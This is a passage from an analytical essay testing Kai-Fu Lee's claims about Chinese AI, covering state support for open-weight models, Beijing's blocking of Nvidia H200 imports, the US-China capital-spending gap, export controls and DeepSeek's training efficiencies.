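The 2017 plan shows that officials already liked the idea of sharing software, so policy did not simply follow the companies. A company that published a model in 2023 could expect official approval. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' account, traces the government's interest in open innovation to American sanctions on Chinese technology companies from 2018 onwards. The government wanted to make core technologies at home while keeping its access to ideas from abroad.

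But a general principle from 2017 can't explain why some companies published their best language models years later and others didn't. The AI+ plan was more specific, but it mainly offered support and incentives. For example, it encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' professional records. Moonshot and Baidu had already followed DeepSeek in publishing weights when the plan came out.

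Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions Xi's April 2025 call for self-reliance in AI software and hardware alongside Lee's denial. The call is weak evidence about openness, because a country could pursue self-reliance just as well with closed models.

The order of events doesn't rule out that officials privately encouraged companies long before publishing a plan. But the public record fits a government that was friendly to open source and became enthusiastic once Chinese models succeeded abroad.

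### How openness serves the state

Open models now help the Chinese government, even if companies first published them for commercial reasons. Cheap models that anyone can adapt make it easier to meet the AI+ targets for adoption. They also help Chinese chipmakers, which can tune their hardware to a published model without waiting for its developer. At the Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo saw Huawei, Moore Threads and other manufacturers showing groups of chips labelled as tested or ready for leading Chinese models.

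Open models make China look generous abroad while Washington restricts access to American technology. Xi offered 5,000 AI training places to people from developing countries in his July 2026 speech. On the day before the conference opened, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Loke thinks Beijing wants to be an affordable and reliable supplier whose technology other countries can build on. Chinese companies' open models give Beijing something valuable to offer those countries, and the government did not have to pay for most of the development.

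The government could also stop companies from publishing their best models. In July Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the government was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after officials had met large technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access. Because the government promotes publication when it could end it, it is partly responsible for the practice continuing.

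This makes Lee's second claim more convincing about the past than the present. Market competition can explain why companies began to publish weights, but by 2026 the government was also making organised use of them.

Companies' statements about this deserve some caution. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close their models. But they had reason to be tactful at a conference that Xi had opened, and their freedom to publish models doesn't show that they could refuse to. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, which the same leaders described as a business decision. That is more persuasive evidence against an order to publish.

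Export controls on models would be a harder test of the companies' freedom. Press reports of a plan for such controls differ from what the laboratories told Graylin, and he offers three possible explanations. The companies may not know of the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than a general ban on open weights.

### The block on Nvidia's H200 chips

The Chinese state has been far more forceful over chips. The H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still better for training models than the Chinese alternatives. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. The US rule that followed in January capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has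 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. But in January Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials called in technology companies and warned them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person who knew of the instructions called them "basically a ban for now".

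Beijing had done something similar in August 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export rules. It told companies to stop buying H20s over security concerns, which left 700,000 of the chips without buyers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

The policy on the H200 then wavered. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described reports that Beijing had approved imports, and Nvidia restarted production. By May the US government had cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says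 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

Beijing finally let in some of Nvidia's H200 chips in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under individual import licences. Most of the H200s that each company could buy under its US licence had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The government therefore seems to have cared more about saving the home market for Chinese chips than about keeping its companies away from Nvidia altogether.

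By November, about 600,000 H200s, worth about $16 billion at January's price, were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. In the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to about $900,000. Eight chips would have cost about $216,000 at January's price. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

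Beijing held back the chips in Hong Kong, but Washington also kept many chips out of China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American suppliers asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips of various kinds, and the US government approved 879,868, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

The government's motives for blocking H200s are less certain. It wants to depend less on American technology and to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers. It reportedly also worries that the H200s have hidden weaknesses, because they pass through the United States on their way to China. In January, some of Reuters' sources thought the block might be a bargaining tool in talks with Washington. By July, officials were reportedly offering a compromise in which companies could train models on a limited number of H200s but should prefer Chinese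 chips for running them.

This was state direction, because companies gave up chips they had ordered when officials told them to. The state used customs rules, licences and meetings, and didn't need to own shares. Counting state investors is therefore a poor way to measure government control. ByteDance and Tencent are private companies but had to obey over chips, while DeepSeek took state money and set most of the terms.

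Beijing's encouragement alone had achieved less. Chinese developers kept renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres even though Beijing wanted them to use domestic ones. Tencent began to consider moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only after Washington restricted those rentals in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

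The H200 block weakens the idea that Chinese AI companies are simply private businesses that answer to their investors, but it also gives some support to Lee's second claim. Reporters learned of the January instructions within days, even though officials never announced them. An order to publish model weights would have had to reach many companies over several years, so it would probably have leaked too, though quieter forms of pressure might not have.

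## Why Chinese companies spend less on computing

If Chinese AI companies could buy all the chips they wanted, they would probably still spend much less on computing than American companies do. This supports part of Lee's third claim, that low spending on computing comes mainly from frugality. But several of the largest companies weren't frugal in 2026. They spent more cash than their businesses brought in and still ran short of chips. A lack of capital and paying customers explains more of the gap with the United States than frugality does.

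### What the claim implies

Lee's third claim is hard to test because it depends on what the companies would have done without export controls. The controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so Chinese companies have never been through an AI boom with unrestricted access to chips.

Lee thinks Chinese companies would have spent little even without the controls. In a talk at Stanford, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), he said the controls forbid training on a scale that Chinese companies probably wouldn't attempt and couldn't pay for. The first reason is about frugality, but the second is about a lack of money.

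Lee argues that Chinese companies can spend less because the leading companies will all reach AGI, or something just short of it, within six to 12 months of one another. He asked why a company should spend a trillion dollars when it could spend a billion and learn from those that had spent the trillion. The real choice is less extreme, since all the big American companies together will spend about $800 billion on data centres in 2026. Lee conceded that export controls are a "nuisance" for a company that wants to spend a billion dollars on training and can't get the chips.

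Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports Lee's remark that the controls shaped Chinese strategy. This can be true even if the controls are not the main reason for low spending. A frugal company might have chosen a small budget anyway, then changed its engineering because it had to spend the money on weaker chips.

### The export controls

Washington has revised the controls several times:

| Date | What the United States did |
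|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Tightened both sets of limits and closed ways around them |
| December 2024 | Revised the rules again and extended their reach over goods made abroad |
| January 2025 | Announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | Decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
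| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said the 2023 rules reinforced those from 2022.

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not import. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible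 military use. The warning made such deals riskier but did not ban them.

### How large the gap is

Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies' capital spending on AI to grow by 103 per cent in 2026, to $139 billion, and to reach $193 billion in 2027. It estimates that the Chinese build-out is 15 to 20 per cent the size of the American one. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026).

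The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* reports estimates by researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, who argue that the gap between Chinese and American AI investment is narrower than technology companies' capital spending suggests. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) cites forecasts that Chinese technology giants will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres as American ones.

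| Estimate for 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium, AI capex | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 17% |
| Moody's, large technology companies' capex | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion | 18–21% |
| China Finance 40 Forum, large technology companies' capex | – | – | About 12% |
| China Finance 40 Forum, all AI spending | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |
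| Hindustan Times, technology giants' data centres | – | Over $740 billion | Under 10% |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different companies and costs. Rhodium includes telephone companies, Huawei and independent data-centre operators, which a count of internet giants would leave out. The Forum's broadest figure adds $60 billion for training and running models to $160 billion of capex. The capex alone is 19 per cent of the American total, close to what Rhodium and Moody's found. The 26 per cent is a fair comparison only if the $840 billion includes the cost of training and running models too. The Forum's broadest figure may also count some computing twice, once when a cloud company builds a data centre and again when a model developer pays to use it.

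Capex is also an incomplete measure of how much computing a company pays for. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as its capex of 52.8 billion yuan. Computing rented abroad doesn't appear in the renter's capex either. But the American figures leave out a lot too, since the six largest American cloud companies have about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases, most of which haven't started.

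Land and construction are also cheaper in China, so a dollar builds more there. At the end of 2025 China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States had 52, according to the International Energy Agency. The gap looks much smaller by this measure than by spending, but gigawatts measure electrical power, and a gigawatt of older chips does far less AI work than a gigawatt of Nvidia's latest.

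### Spending compared with revenue

Chinese companies spend less than American ones in dollars, but they spend more relative to what their models earn:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ARR from AI models | $10.7 billion | $105 billion |
| Capex in 2026 | $139 billion | $800 billion |
| ARR per dollar of capex | 7.7 cents | 13 cents |

The American ARR covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it leaves out what Google and others earn from their models. The Chinese figure leaves out Tencent and Baidu. If the American total were cut by a fifth to allow for what OpenAI and Anthropic owe their cloud partners, the ratio would still be 10.5 cents. Capex also pays for other uses of AI, such as advertising systems, and for models that will earn money in later years.

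Even so, the comparison fits poorly with Lee's account. China's model developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, yet Chinese companies are building about a sixth as much computing infrastructure as American ones, which is more than a frugal industry with so little revenue might have built.

### The evidence for frugality

The best evidence for Lee's view comes from before the export controls. He told his Stanford audience that when researchers became excited about transformers, the design behind today's language models, very few of China's tech giants would pay for the chips. Researchers at Baidu and Alibaba wanted a thousand or more but didn't get them, because nobody could show how the technology would make money. American companies were more willing to take that risk. Lee says that he unsuccessfully urged large companies to invest, and that a government-backed institute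 in Beijing was the first to buy a thousand chips.

No US rule stopped Chinese companies from buying those chips. They chose to be cautious about a technology that was still unproven, and by Lee's account they began to invest heavily once ChatGPT appeared.

The gap in capital spending also began before the controls. An essay by the Jinduan Research Institute, translated in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, compares seven Chinese internet companies with Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Chinese companies spent a sixth as much as the American ones in 2020 and a tenth as much in 2024. If they had kept to a sixth, they would have spent two-thirds more in 2024, but still far less than the American companies. The essay calls the controls an "excuse" for low investment.

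These figures should be read with caution. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who publishes ChinAI, warns that essays of this kind often give no sources, and finds it odd that this one leaves out ByteDance. Capex in 2020 also included much spending that had little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the American companies were larger and richer. The sixfold gap shows that something besides chip controls kept Chinese spending low, but that need not have been frugality.

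The essay's most striking example is Tencent, which in 2024 spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments, more than twice its capex. Tencent clearly had money it could have invested, but it may have returned cash to shareholders because it couldn't buy the chips it wanted. The buybacks are therefore as consistent with a chip shortage as with frugality.

Natural frugality is unlikely to explain why Tencent held back in 2024, because its spending rose sharply within two years. Its capex was about 79 billion yuan in the whole of 2025 and 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The third-quarter figure was 39 per cent of that quarter's revenue. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was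 negative 69.1 billion yuan, and that the company ended the quarter with more debt than cash.

Other companies have changed too. ByteDance raised its spending plan so much that it accounts for more of China's 2026 increase than any other company. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, and at that rate it would spend its planned three-year total of 380 billion yuan in less than a year and a half. Lee could still call these companies pragmatic, since rising demand may have persuaded them that the investment would be profitable. But pragmatic companies spend heavily when they expect a good return, so pragmatism explains low spending only if they have some reason to expect a poor one.

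Moody's describes Chinese companies' borrowing as disciplined and notes that the cloud providers have large cash reserves. American companies have borrowed much more freely, with five of them raising a net $163 billion through debt in the first half of 2026.

### Scarce chips

Hindustan Times disagrees with Lee almost completely, arguing that Chinese companies have had enough capital but too few chips to buy with it. American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the weaker ones. Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall, partly because the American controls also cover advanced chipmaking tools.

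Rhodium's account supports this. It attributes the fall in Tencent's capital spending during 2025 to difficulty getting AI chips. Alibaba was better placed because it designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad. Spending rose faster in 2026, as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC increased output and companies expected to receive more of Nvidia's H200 chips.

Orders for H200s are good evidence of what Chinese companies would buy if they could. Before Beijing blocked most imports of the chip, Chinese customers had ordered about $54 billion worth. By comparison, Moody's puts the leading companies' total capex for 2025 at $65 billion. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the true demand was probably lower. Still, orders this large would be hard to explain if the companies didn't want much computing power.

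In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu also said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, and cited the controls among the reasons. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to allow H200 imports. That is plausible, and if true, it makes their pessimism about the race less reliable but shows that their companies wanted to buy the expensive chips.

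A company can have enough chips for one purpose and too few for another. In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough to train models for several years, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Tencent*. It also said that year that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, because it was keeping chips for its own use rather than renting them to customers. By October 2026 it had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, but Oracle dropped the deal in November.

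In July 2026 Lee said that any shortage of chips in China came from companies' frugality or insufficient supply, not from US export controls. But the controls are one reason supply is short. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, says that SMIC is working at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Beijing is also responsible, because it has kept out chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

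### Scarce capital

According to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), Logan Wright of Rhodium told the *New York Times* that limits on financing will probably be "more decisive" than chips in the long run. Chips could still be the tighter limit now, since companies can't spend all their money on them while they are scarce. Once chips become plentiful, companies may run out of money before they run out of chips to buy.

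Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. The Chinese figure understates the money available, because the big internet companies pay for much of their AI work with money from their other businesses. The gap may have narrowed in 2026, since DeepSeek's two funding rounds alone raised about $23 billion.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has nevertheless said that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". In the leaked transcript, he also told investors that only a lack of compute kept DeepSeek's models from being larger. He wants to train larger models, so he isn't describing frugality. The new money will help, but OpenAI and Anthropic together burn more cash in a year than DeepSeek raised in both rounds.

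Lee gave a similar reason when his own company, 01.AI, stopped training large models. He called the choice practical and told the Stanford audience that he "saw no prospect of raising a billion dollars."

A shortage of capital is a weaker explanation for the conglomerates' lower spending. Tencent made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and Alibaba could sell new shares to pay for AI. But the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The five largest American spenders are also using up nearly all their cash, but they can borrow more easily. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and on selling shares, and the STAR 50 index of Shanghai technology shares has fallen 43 per cent since late July.

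American policy has probably made the shortage of capital worse. Under the export controls, the unofficial price of servers with H200s tripled, so the same budget bought a third as much computing power. The ban on American investment in Chinese AI companies has also cut off a source of money.

### Weak demand

A company that expects customers to pay little for AI has good reason to build fewer data centres. Lee said at Stanford that American businesses pay well for AI software, the software companies pay the model developers, and the developers use the income to build better models. He said this cycle had not yet started in China, where he thought the use of cloud computing was six or seven years behind.

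Many Chinese organisations are also unprepared to use AI widely. Small hospitals that tried DeepSeek's models found they had no computer systems to collect and process the data the models needed, according to Minval Politika. Some rural hospitals still keep patients' records on paper.

But demand for AI is strong by some measures. Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy has passed 10 million daily users and processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, and the company's cloud revenue grew by 35 per cent in a year. Too few customers will pay enough to cover the cost, which limits how much a company can sensibly invest. The company can still run out of chips, because serving people who pay little or nothing also takes computing power.

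Lack of demand and lack of capital are hard to separate, because investors give less money to companies with poor sales. A book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published in June attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency to a combination of tighter capital, limited computing power and a smaller domestic profit pool. This combination fits the record of the past two years better than any single cause does.

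### The November 2026 rule

The new American rule on foreign data centres offers a partial test of whether Chinese companies use little computing power mainly because they want little. If so, losing access to rented chips should not hurt them much.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing capacity. A supplier can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several linked data centres or by selling through an intermediary, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule exempts computing power that a company uses only for commercial recommendation systems, software that chooses videos or products for users.

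The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That is low for a company that trains frontier models. If Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips were as powerful as H100s, the deal would have been more than 130 times the limit.

Chinese companies rely heavily on computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing supply and smuggled chips another fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the overseas share at roughly 30 per cent. Before the rule, the institute had expected overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The rule therefore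 threatens much of the companies' planned growth as well as the capacity they already use.

Several companies have since reported or predicted delays:

| Company | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Slower development of its next model; withdrawal from some prepaid computing contracts |
| Moonshot | Major releases 12 months or more apart instead of six, if it loses all overseas access |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 possibly delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later |
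| Alibaba | Possible cut to its long-term target for data-centre expansion |

Sinica reports that Tencent withdrew from the contracts. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent does not expect serious harm to its cloud revenue, because cloud customers mostly run finished models, and Chinese chips can do that. Lee made a similar distinction at Stanford, where he said that Chinese chips, except perhaps Huawei's, were of little use for training but perfectly capable of running models.

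Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up the loss, and that the next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe and reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

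Z.ai is a less clear case. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says these safeguards will have an effect sooner, by slowing updates to existing models, while losing overseas computing power will mainly affect the large training runs for new flagships.

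Most of these effects are still predictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The reports on Moonshot and Z.ai rely on anonymous sources, and Tencent and Alibaba may welcome an outside reason for slower progress. But the companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Moonshot, for example, has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, and a year between major models would worry investors.

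*Will US export controls 'slow down' China's AI development?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, rejects the idea that the rule will slow China's progress. It argues that earlier controls only produced stronger momentum inside China, citing DeepSeek's efficient R1 model as an example. This is closer to the explanation Lee rejects than to his own, because it treats efficiency as a response to American pressure rather than a natural habit of Chinese companies.

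The delays are evidence against Lee's suggestion that the controls mostly forbid things Chinese companies wouldn't do anyway. Moonshot's abandoned deal was tiny by American standards, so the controls can hurt even companies with no plans for a trillion-dollar project.

The rule may affect the companies' spending much less. Tencent expects its capex to stay near its current peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. It can buy Chinese chips instead, but those may give it less computing power for the price. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links many processors and can rival one of Nvidia's systems on some measures, costs about $8 million, according to Sigrid Wang. Export controls can therefore leave a company with less compute even if its budget stays the same, which is one reason spending alone is a poor measure of their effect.

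### What free access to chips would change

The H200 orders allow a rough estimate of how much more Chinese companies would spend without the controls. If they had received every chip they ordered, and paid for them on top of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects for 2026, their spending would have reached $193 billion, or 24 per cent of the American total. The extra $54 billion would have closed only about 8 per cent of the gap between Chinese and American spending.

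This estimate could be too high, because some of the H200s would have replaced Chinese chips that the companies bought. It could also be too low, because the companies would have wanted Nvidia's newer, more expensive chips as well. But they would have needed about $600 billion more to match American spending, and there is no sign in their revenue or financing that they could have afforded it.

Over several years, unrestricted access to chips might have made a larger difference. Companies with more computing power could have trained better models and served more customers, and the extra sales could have attracted more investment. Some of the current shortage of capital and paying customers may be a delayed effect of the controls. The sixfold gap in 2020 suggests that much of the difference would have remained, but nobody can say how quickly Chinese companies would have expanded after ChatGPT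 if they could have bought the same chips as their American rivals.

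## What chip limits changed in how Chinese models are built

Most of the methods that make Chinese models cheap would save money on any chip, and American companies use versions of many of them. The export controls had narrower effects. They led DeepSeek to rearrange how its chips share work, probably kept its training cluster small, and gave Chinese companies a reason to try training on Huawei's chips.

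This gives some support to Lee's third claim, that low spending on computing comes mainly from frugality, because a frugal company would have adopted most of these methods even without export controls. But DeepSeek has used much of what it saved to train larger models.

*How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, a popular article from the University of Technology Sydney, gives the controls a larger role. It presents DeepSeek's success as an unintended result of them. According to the article, DeepSeek learned to get more out of the chips it had because it couldn't keep buying more. DeepSeek has published enough engineering detail to check this claim method by method.

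### Doing less work for each token

A language model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of them to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

In DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, most layers have 256 of these experts. A small router scores them for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. One more expert processes every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek lowers the scores of overused experts during training and raises those of underused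 ones.

DeepSeek also saves memory. To write each new token, a model uses intermediate results from all the earlier ones. It stores these results in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them, and the cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V2 model, from May 2024, introduced a compressed cache that keeps a short list of numbers for each token, from which the model can reconstruct those results.

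Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare DeepSeek's models with two dense ones, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Calculations per token in training | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 155 billion | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
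| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache would take up about 7 gigabytes and Llama's about 52. A server running V3 can therefore handle more customers at once.

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation with 8-bit ones, which take half the memory and can in theory double the speed. They are also less precise, so errors can build up. If one value is very large, the system has to scale a whole group of numbers to fit it, and the small ones then round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value would affect only the numbers in its group. In tests on smaller models, this kept the error within 0.25 per cent of 16-bit training.

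None of these methods works around a specific restriction on DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. Zhao and his co-authors, who include DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, describe the two chips as similar except that the H800 has slower links to other chips and is worse at very high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly use. A company with few chips has more reason to use each one efficiently, but so does a company that wants to undercut its rivals.

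DeepSeek had that commercial reason by the time of V2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that a server with eight H800s cost about $15 an hour in China and could bring in $50 an hour at DeepSeek's prices. SemiAnalysis used DeepSeek's own figure for peak speed and assumed the server was never idle, but its estimate left plenty of room for profit at very low prices.

### The H800's slower links

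A server holds eight H800s, which exchange data over fast internal links. A slower network connects the servers. Nvidia cut the speed of the internal links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with US rules.

The clearest case of an export rule changing DeepSeek's engineering is how the company divided training work among its chips. Developers often split each large calculation among several chips, a method called tensor parallelism, but the chips then have to exchange partial results constantly. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided this method in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. DeepSeek instead put different layers of the model, and different experts, on different chips.

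Much of DeepSeek's other work on communication dealt with a problem that its mixture-of-experts design had made worse. V3's experts are spread across many servers, so tokens have to travel between them. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time moving data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips calculate on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. The H800's slow links were a reason to avoid mixture-of-experts, but DeepSeek accepted the extra traffic because the design saved so much calculation.

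DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four of eight servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the server's internal links then pass it to the right chips. This can halve the traffic between servers. Zhao and colleagues describe the limit as designed for the H800, whose internal links are about four times as fast as its network connection. But on an H100 with the same network, the internal links would be about nine times as fast as the network connection, so the limit would make sense there too.

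Some of the hardware problems DeepSeek solved had nothing to do with export controls. The H800 loses precision when it adds up the results of 8-bit calculations, so DeepSeek regularly moved the running totals to another part of the chip that could add them more exactly. Zhao and colleagues describe this loss of precision as a weakness of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

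The controls may have mattered most by limiting how many chips DeepSeek could use. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 of them, eight times as many as it used for V3. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They don't say whose rules they mean, but US export controls are the obvious candidate. The network was also cheap, at about $4,400 per connection compared with about $7,500 for a more conventional one, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek had all the chips it wanted.

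### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek calculated the cost by counting GPU hours, in which one chip works for one hour, and assuming that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
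| Post-training, which refines how the model answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

These figures are plausible. On 2,048 chips, the main training would have taken 54 days, and DeepSeek says it finished in less than two months without repeating any of it. The assumed rent is also reasonable. SemiAnalysis' figure of $15 an hour for eight chips is just under $1.90 per chip, which would make the total $5.2 million.

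The total covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the training of the DeepSeek R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. Buying the chips would have cost much more than renting them for two months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* gives a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million.

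The figure is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but poor evidence of what it costs to run a company that can produce such a model. Comparing it with an American company's yearly budget, rather than with the cost of another model's final training run, exaggerates the difference in cost.

### What Lee said about Yi-Lightning

Lee made a similar claim about his own company's model shortly before V3 came out. 01.AI released Yi-Lightning in October 2024, and Lee said the following month that it had taken 2,000 GPUs and $3 million to train. He compared that cost with $80 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

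He then said that having few GPUs and little money had made his company inventive. TechRadar's *OpenAI spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4* quotes him as citing "limited access to GPUs due to the US regulations". He added that Chinese companies had less money because investors valued them less than American ones.

At other times in 2024, Lee also described 01.AI's approach as a preference. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports that the company wanted to make AI affordable instead of building enormous, expensive models. Lee compared such a model to an amazing spaceship that might be no use for getting from Sacramento to San Francisco. But in the same interview he also called necessity the mother of invention. Speaking to CIW, a news site about China's internet industry, he credited China's large supply of skilled and hardworking engineers.

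In 2024, Lee gave both kinds of explanation, but he put scarcity first when explaining Yi-Lightning's low cost. By November 2026, he considered frugality the main reason. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought the industry as a whole was less constrained than his start-up had been.

There is some evidence that chips were not 01.AI's tightest limit. In 2023 Lee said the company had enough GPUs to carry out its plans for a year and a half, which would have covered Yi-Lightning's release, though it may have planned around the chips it could get. When Lee explained in January 2025 why it was giving up very large models, he talked mostly about cost, saying "Startups must carefully allocate every dollar" in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*.

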